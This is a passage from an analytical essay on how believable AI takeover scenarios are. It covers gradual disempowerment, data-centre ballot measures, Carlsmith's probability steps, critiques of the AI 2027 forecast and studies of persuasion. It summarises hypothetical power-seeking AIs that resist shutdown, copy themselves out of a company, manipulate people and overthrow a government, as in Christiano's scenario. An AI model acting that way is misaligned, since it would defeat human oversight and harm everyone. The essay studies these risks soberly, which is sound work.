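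Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the course of events. In one, people act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not they are right. Workers might organise against AI because of layoffs that had another cause, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers think it will. The workers' movement would then provoke a countermovement. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. He compares the radicals to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, but notes that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

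Countries would also handle AI differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, China's government keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States leaves more to companies. Early decisions can also last a long time, as when Britain settled a dispute over railway track width by law in 1846. Individuals will respond differently to AIs in their private lives. Some will become attached to them, while others will feel that the AIs are limiting their freedom and rebel, which psychologists call reactance.

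Not all of these processes would help the opposition. Attachment gives AI more defenders, and an early decision that is hard to reverse could be a bad one. Jedlička accepts this and argues only that the future could unfold in many more ways than the gradual stories suggest.

Jedlička's most distinctive prediction is that a "social singularity" could come before the "technological singularity", a term many people use for a threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. The social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold. Frightened voters might elect governments that stop the development of AI, in which case the forecast of a technological singularity would have helped to prevent it. But governments might also crush a revolt and come out stronger. Jedlička gives no date or probability, and admits that events could unfold as the gradual stories describe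 for a long time before unrest broke out.

Jedlička's account also depends on protest becoming strong enough to redirect AI, a step that needs more support. He himself says that the Luddites and the farm workers who later broke threshing machines often had only a short-lived direct effect.

Kulveit had answered a similar objection 18 months earlier, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He complained that people kept moving the problem from one part of society to another. When he told them workers would lose economic power, they said the state would redistribute the money. When he said the state might stop caring about its citizens, they relied on culture and democracy. When he said culture might change too, they went back to economics or government. The same reply works against some of Jedlička's argument. A protest movement needs money, a way to communicate and a government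 that responds to it, and if AI weakens all of these together, a movement that could win today might lose in 20 years. But this only answers the case for late opposition, and Jedlička expects people to act early, while they still have most of their power.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

An early test came in the United States on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on (CNBC count, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reported that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected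 a review requirement for certain developments.

These votes followed earlier ones. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% for a ban, which stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). *Public opposition to construction of new data centers* reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion data centre.

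There are also signs of a countermovement. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* describes how groups tied to an energy company spent nearly $300,000 trying and failing to unseat Steve Carra, a Republican state legislator who criticised data centres. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI and Oracle are getting a huge data centre, a referendum backed by the project's critics passed by two to one, but business groups challenged it in court.

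This is good evidence for Jedlička against any story in which the public just watches. People organised and won before AI had taken most of their jobs, while companies still needed land, electricity and local permission.

But most of these voters probably weren't trying to stop humanity from losing control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control and how fast the industry is building. A ban stops a building whatever the voters' reasons, but those reasons affect what happens next. A company that paid for its own clean power might win over people who were angry about bills, but it would have a harder time with people who didn't want AI to run the economy.

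The figure of 40 out of 41 also overstates national opposition, since campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, so a developer that one town turns away can try another. This is a small version of the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a place that refuses loses the investment to another. To choose between them and Jedlička, researchers would have to find out whether the votes slow construction overall or only move it. A lasting national limit would be much stronger evidence for Jedlička than any number of local bans.

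A data centre is also an unusually easy target for opponents, because it is large, noisy and close to people's homes. The gradual stories are mostly about changes the public doesn't vote on, such as a company replacing its accounts department with AI or a minister starting to ask an AI what to do. But these changes all need computers, so opponents could slow them down by blocking enough data centres.

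### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe, which requires the loss of human control to be permanent. If people lost control for 50 years and then got it back, that would be terrible, but it wouldn't end humanity's prospects. The story could still be true and worth worrying about if the loss were temporary, but the paper's conclusion would be too strong.

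The best argument that a gradual loss of control would be permanent is about human labour. Even the cruellest governments in history needed people to work and fight for them, which put some limit on what they could do and how long they could last. A fully automated state wouldn't have that limit. By then, people might also have forgotten how to run an economy, and any country that returned to human control while its rivals didn't might fall behind them.

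For a gradual loss of control to be permanent, people's chances of regaining control have to keep shrinking. If they had a constant 10% chance each decade, they would have about a 65% chance of regaining it within a century, and would almost certainly do so eventually. If the chance started at 10% and halved every decade, they would have only about a 19% chance of ever regaining it. These figures are made up, but Kulveit and colleagues do predict shrinking chances, since each kind of influence that people lose makes the others harder to keep.

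Davidson wondered why people could never take back control if the AIs weren't seeking power. If the AIs would resist, the gradual story turns into the second part of Christiano's story, and the writer has to explain how the AIs win. If a small group of people uses obedient AIs to keep everyone else out of power, most of humanity may have lost its influence for good, but some humans are still in charge.

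The remaining possibility is competition. The AIs would obey an order to hand back control, but no country dares to give it because its rivals might not do the same. This version needs neither an AI rebellion nor a dictator, but the rivalry has to last as long as the loss of control does. The rivals must never reach an enforceable agreement, and none of them can win outright, because the winner would no longer need to give up control to keep up with rivals.

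## What do probabilities add to a story?

Nations that compete forever, a disease that nobody notices and an AI that hides its aims for decades are all possible, so people who argue about these stories often end up arguing about how likely each part is. Some writers have tried to settle these arguments by estimating probabilities.

The probability of a whole story is lower than many readers expect. If one event has a 60% chance, and a second has an 80% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 48%. Each new detail can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged. Yudkowsky, drawing on an experiment from the early 1980s, warned that a detailed story can still feel more believable.

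### Poland and the forecasters

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

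The invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone, because they include it. But the typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the break alone. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They gave such a flood a 2.2% chance, but gave a California earthquake that causes one a 3.1% chance.

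Neither group of forecasters saw the other group's question, so nobody contradicted themselves. One online commenter defended the group that gave the higher figure, arguing that its question had reminded it of a plausible cause that the other group may have overlooked. On this view, the other group's estimate was too low. This defence is reasonable, and it suggests that scenarios can help forecasters notice causes they would otherwise miss. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability.

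Readers can't easily tell whether a takeover story has shown them a real route to takeover or is just coherent. As a check, they can re-estimate the probability of AI takeover by any route after reading. Someone who gives the Sable plot a 5% chance has to give AI takeover by any route at least 5%, and if that seems too high, they should lower their estimate for Sable.

Asking for counts instead of percentages also reduces the error. In another of the experiments, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% made the mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer based a wider criticism on such differences, but Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that people make large, systematic errors about frequencies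 too.

Yudkowsky doubted that knowing about the error would protect anyone for long. In *Burdensome Details*, he wrote that people may correct themselves when they see the two options side by side, but futurists could still persuade them to accept a large set of unsupported claims with a few strong ones in the middle.

Tversky and Kahneman observed that people overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed, and underestimate the chance that one of many unlikely problems will ruin it. This bias affects both sides of the AI debate. A takeover story follows the AI's plan and leaves out most of the accidents that might ruin it. A company's plan for keeping an AI under control is also a series of likely steps, and it can also fail in ways nobody listed.

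### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the steps. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The probability for each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
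|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AIs that are very capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AIs in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
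| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. In May 2022 he said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

His steps are much broader than the events in a story. Any method of taking power would satisfy the fifth, including ones nobody has thought of, so it doesn't depend on diamond machines or a particular virus. He therefore avoids most of the drop in probability that comes from adding detail.

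The "magic step" objection mostly concerns the fifth step. A reader may accept that companies will build powerful AIs, that some will misbehave and that the damage could be enormous, but still not see how a very expensive disaster becomes a permanent loss of human power. If that reader gives this step a 4% chance instead of 40%, the overall probability falls from about 5% to about 0.5%.

Other critics would change different numbers. Newport doubts that superintelligence will come from AIs programming better versions of themselves, so he would probably lower the first probability. Aaronson thinks great intelligence is hard to combine with a mindless aim, which is a reason to lower the third. The table shows that people who all call the story far-fetched may disagree about why.

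A reader who wants to choose between 40% and 4% has to go back to the evidence about hacking, robots, persuasion and human defences, because the arithmetic in the table doesn't favour either figure. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every step of his argument, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. Reviewers who worked through the same argument reached totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

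Probabilities make it easier to see which parts of an estimate new evidence should change. Companies now sell AIs that carry out long tasks by themselves, so Carlsmith's first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain would raise the total to about 10%, with the other four steps unchanged, including the one that critics call magic.

### Can multiplying make the answer too small?

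Yudkowsky has objected to estimates of this kind, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks a person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each one a modest-sounding probability.

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast about Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and suggested a 50% chance for each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. An unlikely event can happen without the forecast being wrong, but Yudkowsky thought the method was faulty for three reasons.

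First, people forget to update the odds of later steps after assuming the earlier ones happened. If Trump survived the first three stages, he must have had more support than Silver assumed, so his chances in the later ones should have been much better than 50%. Second, people dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, even when a step is that likely. Third, the list may leave out other ways to reach the same result.

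The second problem gets worse as the list gets longer. Suppose a writer divides Carlsmith's fifth step into four smaller ones, each with a true probability of 80%. The chance that all four happen is about 41%, close to his original figure. If the writer cautiously estimates 70% for each, the result drops to 24%.

Carlsmith's own total is also sensitive to small errors. Adding ten percentage points to each of his first five figures and raising the last to 100% gives about 13%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives about 1.6%. Because multiplication magnifies errors in either direction, Yudkowsky's objection works only if people usually guess too low.

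The forecasters in Istanbul overestimated the probability of a sequence of events when they judged it as a single story. People could easily make both mistakes, overestimating the probability of a takeover when they read about it and underestimating it when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a question into parts gave some protection against errors like the one about Poland, but that people still had to supply many of the numbers by intuition.

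Assuming that the earlier steps have happened doesn't always make the later ones more likely either. By Carlsmith's fifth step, alignment has proved difficult and companies have used dangerous AIs anyway, which reflects badly on their judgement. But AIs have also just done a trillion dollars of damage, and governments might respond much more forcefully than before. Whether that warning would come early enough is a main point of disagreement, which a single figure of 40% doesn't show.

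Yudkowsky's third complaint is weaker against Carlsmith than against Silver, because Carlsmith's fifth step includes every method of takeover. The complaint would apply to anyone who used his total as an estimate of all AI risk, since it leaves out risks such as dictators who use obedient AIs.

### How AI 2027 calculated a date

*AI 2027* also came with probabilities, but its most detailed calculation estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the programming for AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people.

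The forecasters started from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long programming tasks take skilled people, then estimates the longest tasks an AI can do at a chosen success rate. In early 2025, the best AI could do tasks that took people about 15 minutes, with an 80% success rate. One forecaster on the project thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks that take people about six weeks, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, put the figure at ten years.

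The forecasters then estimated how quickly the 15 minutes would grow. They gave about a 40% chance to steady growth, in which the length doubles at regular intervals. They gave roughly the same chance to a faster curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. They ran the calculation many times, varying the uncertain quantities, to produce a range of dates.

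titotal, the physicist who had examined diamondoid bacteria, published a long criticism of the model in June 2025. The faster curve has an odd property. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. The sum of this endless series is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore fits an infinite number of doublings into less than four years, and it reaches any target by about the start of 2029, however low the starting point is.

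A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

A formula that breaks down eventually can still be useful for a few years, and the authors only used it until the AI reached their target. titotal's more serious complaint was that they gave hardly any reason for choosing that curve. titotal drew two curves that fitted the only 11 data points about equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other predicted tasks lasting a few months. With other plausible-sounding assumptions, titotal could get a superhuman coder in less than a year, in ten years or never.

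The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made research only 3–30% faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct them. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said that their forecast was the best in the world and that others should try to do better. This is a rather weak defence of the model, because the best available forecast may still be unreliable. Even FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped to write the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

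### Revisions in both directions

The new model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 was still sensitive to the shape of the curve. When one user removed the assumption that each doubling gets easier, the arrival of an "automated coder" moved to 2042. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

News reports discussed the longer forecasts that came with the new model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what they considered common misunderstandings about how far their views had moved. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines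 Update* (2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project accepted much of the criticism of its original method. It wrote that relying on the length of tasks AI can complete had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what length would qualify an AI as an automated coder, and disagreements about the curve of task length over time could lead to very different dates. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

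The programming method starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI had doubled programmers' speed, a gain of 100%. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean programming at 20 times the original speed, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They said they had tried not to look at the results first but might still have been subconsciously biased.

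AI then sped up progress more than they had expected. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

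In their latest forecast, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, partly disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought they should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their own progress.

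The surprise supports titotal's complaint that the forecasts were more precise than the evidence allowed, since a good model should rarely give less than a 4% chance to something that happens three months later. But it doesn't support anyone who took the complaint as a reason to expect slow progress, because progress in this case was faster than the model predicted.

But better dates wouldn't answer the "magic step" objection. They mainly concern Carlsmith's first step, which is about when people will be able to build very capable AIs. A superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 wouldn't make it any easier for a dozen diseases to spread around the world unnoticed, though it would leave people less time to prepare their defences.

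### Why the likeliest story ends too soon

*AI 2027* described a faster timeline than most of its authors expected when they published it. The story was written by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next event, a method that tends to produce early dates.

Suppose a project has three consecutive stages, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will have the project finish in three years. This is the most likely single path, but it has only a 12.5% chance of happening.

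The most likely total is four years, because one two-year stage and two one-year stages can come in three different orders. The median is six years, the earliest point by which the project is at least 50% likely to be finished. No stage can take less than a year, but any of them can take four, so surprises mostly cause delays.

In MIRI's response to *AI 2027*, Harms compared this to the planning fallacy, the habit of estimating how long a project will take as if nothing will go wrong. He pointed out that a war, a terrorist attack or strict regulation could delay AI by more than a technical breakthrough could speed it up. Forecasts on two sites showed the same pattern in 2025. Their most likely date for human-level AI was around the end of 2027, but their median was 2031.

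Harms predicted that people would later call *AI 2027* too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

One of the scenario's authors said in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that the story was faster than their median forecasts but close to most of the years they each considered most likely, mainly 2027 and 2028. Another participant objected that choosing the most likely next step each time gives a date earlier than even the most likely year. In the three-stage project, for example, the most likely path takes three years, but the most likely total is four.

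In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thought it was valuable to work through a specific possibility, even an unlikely one. That is a good reason to write a scenario, as long as readers don't mistake its dates for the authors' best guesses.

### Should governments use these numbers?

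*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI takeover. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think looks much more precise than it is when written as a number.

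A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either, because good judgement about elections may not carry over to very rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 1% chance of happening on each occasion it could occur, and another gives it 0.1%. If 100 such occasions pass without a disaster, the 1% estimate is still plausible, because there would be a 37% chance of that result even if it were correct. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

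Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgement. A minister who refuses to give a number and then does nothing has acted as if the risk were low. Scott Alexander, answering a similar complaint earlier in 2024, argued that a probability is just a clear way to say how sure someone is, not a claim to special knowledge. "Fairly unlikely" has no better evidence behind it than 10%, and two people can use the phrase without noticing that they disagree.

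A similar argument took place under titotal's criticism of *AI 2027*. titotal recommended plans that would work even if people were badly wrong about how AI develops. One commenter agreed but said such plans are hard to choose without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is. Another thought a bad model could be worse than none, and gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson, who repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

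Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the quality of the numbers, but how much this matters depends on the policy. Buterin's air filters would also protect people from ordinary epidemics, and AI companies have good reasons to prevent theft even if AI never tries to take over. A government could support both measures whether it thought the risk was 0.5% or 5%. Stopping the development of advanced AI for years would cost far more, and a tenfold difference in the risk could change the decision. Lifland and colleagues use their new forecast to call for a pause, so they need better evidence than someone who only recommends air filters. They also say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, a claim that a forecast of dates can't support.

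### Christiano's warning

People can also give a probability without telling a story. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AIs pursue their own goals and ordinary people, or even Donald Trump, would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. The definition doesn't depend on any particular weapon or plan.

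Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He put the three-year risk near 50%, assuming that AI companies take no steps to prevent a takeover, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A statement like this avoids the penalty for adding detail, but a listener who doesn't already trust Christiano's judgement has little to examine.

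He soon filled in some of the story. In his second lecture, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports, he described an AI that recruits human allies, sets people with different aims against one another and makes it unclear who is responsible for what is happening. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, people in the street might not know whether the AI or the government was the problem. A few days later, he gave a fuller scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. As *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises it, a group of AIs inside a company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

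On the podcast, Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover needs such an AI, his 10% implies that about three in ten of the cases where one exists would end in a takeover within the year. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply an equivalent figure of about 8% over decades, which is the chance that humans permanently lose power once very capable AIs exist.

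This comparison is rough because the two calculations define the AIs differently, but Christiano seems to expect both faster progress and a higher chance that such an AI would take over once it exists. In the other seven cases out of ten, the AI might be well aligned, might wait, or might try and fail. A critic who thinks three in ten is too high would need to know how likely Christiano considers each of these outcomes.

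## Did the responses reduce resistance or move it to another step?

Writers have answered the "magic step" objection by changing the weapon, slowing the story down or giving a probability instead of a story, and each answer has met new objections. Perhaps the answers failed, and people who dislike the conclusion will always find another objection. But the answers may also have satisfied some readers, who then had no further objections.

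### Why a leap that works in a novel fails in a forecast

One implausible step can ruin a whole story because everything after it depends on it. If a reader gives one step only a 2% chance, the whole story can't be more likely than that. But readers routinely accept events in novels that they would give less than a 2% chance.

Philosophers have studied what readers refuse to accept in fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, David Hume wrote in 1757 that he could get used to princesses fetching water from a spring and to old poets' mistaken theories, but couldn't enjoy a poem that described vicious behaviour without condemning it. Richard Moran named this reaction "imaginative resistance" in 1994, and Kendall Walton and Tamar Szabó Gendler helped popularize the topic.

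Brian Weatherson wrote a short story to show how this resistance works. A couple stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and hold up traffic. A driver called Craig shoots them both, and the cars drive on over their bodies. The last sentence says that Craig did the right thing, because the couple should have argued somewhere else. Readers accept that the shooting happened in the story but not that it was right. Gendler calls this a "doubling of the narrator," in which readers stop treating the sentence as true in the story and start hearing it as the narrator's opinion, which they want to dispute.

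Philosophers disagree about the cause. Some say readers can't imagine such things, others say readers refuse to, and a few doubt that the reaction exists outside philosophers' examples. Walton's explanation is that whether an act is wrong depends on what the act is, and an author can't change that dependence. Weatherson extended the idea to all claims that can only be true because of more basic facts. If a story describes those facts, they have to support the claim.

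Most of this work is about morality, but Weatherson's rule also fits takeover stories. "The AI took over the world" can only be true because of more basic facts, such as who controls the armies and the power stations. Once a writer describes those facts, they have to amount to a takeover, and the writer can no longer simply declare the AI the winner.

Still, refusing to believe in nanobots isn't quite imaginative resistance, because most readers can easily imagine them. *Sensibilist explanation of imaginative resistance* suggests that people reading fiction set aside some of their beliefs about the world but keep their emotional attitudes. They can accept faster-than-light travel in a novel, but not a massacre presented as admirable. A forecast is about the real world, so a forecaster needs readers to keep their beliefs about it. Readers therefore reject an unsupported invention in a forecast,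 as they would an unsupported moral verdict in a novel.

Many takeover stories are both fiction and argument. Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable, but they put it in a book that calls for a worldwide ban. A reader can enjoy the story and still give it no weight as evidence.

### Absorbed readers notice fewer faults

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, reported four experiments on how absorption in a story affects belief. They called this absorption "transportation" and measured it with questions about mental images, emotion and attention. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall.

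Green and Brock found that readers who felt more absorbed in a story expressed beliefs that fitted it better, and marked less when asked to mark anything that rang false. In the last experiment, some people read under instructions that made them less absorbed, and their beliefs fitted the story less well.

A reader might object to nanobots because they spoiled an absorbing story. But a reader who was never absorbed, perhaps because the whole subject seemed silly, would also be more likely to notice them. Replacing the nanobots with a computer virus should help the first reader, but it won't help the second much, because they will notice something wrong with the virus instead.

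Green and Brock also found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. But the mall stabbing in their story could happen in real life, so readers had no step that looked impossible to reject. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people judge forecasts more strictly than novels.

### Did people change their minds after one reading or talk?

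A few researchers have measured beliefs about AI before and after people read or heard about its dangers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does, at least straight away. They also gave a separate group of 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

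After reading the packet, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were more than 100,000 times more likely if opinions about AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. But the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which made a change harder to measure. Even so, people can become gloomier about AI in general without becoming much more convinced that it will take over.

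Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked in or studied AI, most of them academics. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid near-future scenario, and another, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario raised it no more than the *WIRED* article did.

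Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The written comments are more informative. One expert dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others complained that the writer had just extended a line on a graph. They objected to the forecast that very powerful AI would soon exist, so a better account of how it would take over wouldn't have answered them.

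Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. This fits Field's explanation, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

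A live event had a clearer effect on newcomers. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded and to say how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

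Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

The event can't show how much of the change the talk caused. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people running the survey. Nobody knows how long the change lasted.

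Someone who has heard the case ten times has already taken it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change much, and the experts' reaction isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Kestin and Soares suggest that the two who became less worried may have liked a point about an AI's goals rather than its means of takeover. Kestin had said that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better.

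None of these studies compared two takeover stories that differed in only one step, so they can't show whether removing nanotechnology makes a story more convincing.

### Eight weeks of argument

An hour may be too short to change an informed person's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, gave 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk eight weeks to work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project.

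Half the participants were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The other half were experts who worried about AI. People in effective altruism had recommended them, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. They wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

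The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but persuasion between the two sides was not the main cause. Many participants gave other reasons for changing their estimates. Of the six worried experts who became less worried, three said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

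The Forecasting Research Institute found four main disagreements:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters
- how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Of the four difficulties, only that of killing everyone involves the kind of step that critics call magic, and it is close to Carlsmith's fifth step. A writer who solved that problem completely would still have to convince the sceptics about the other three.

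The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked about a range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics found a rapid catastrophe hardest to believe. They might therefore find a slower story more believable, though their 30% covers much more than AI takeover.

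The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said that demonstrations would change their minds. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of people from opposing sides.

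An example from the institute shows why a good crux can resolve so little of a disagreement. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate more than triples to about 3.4%, which is still far below 25%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%.

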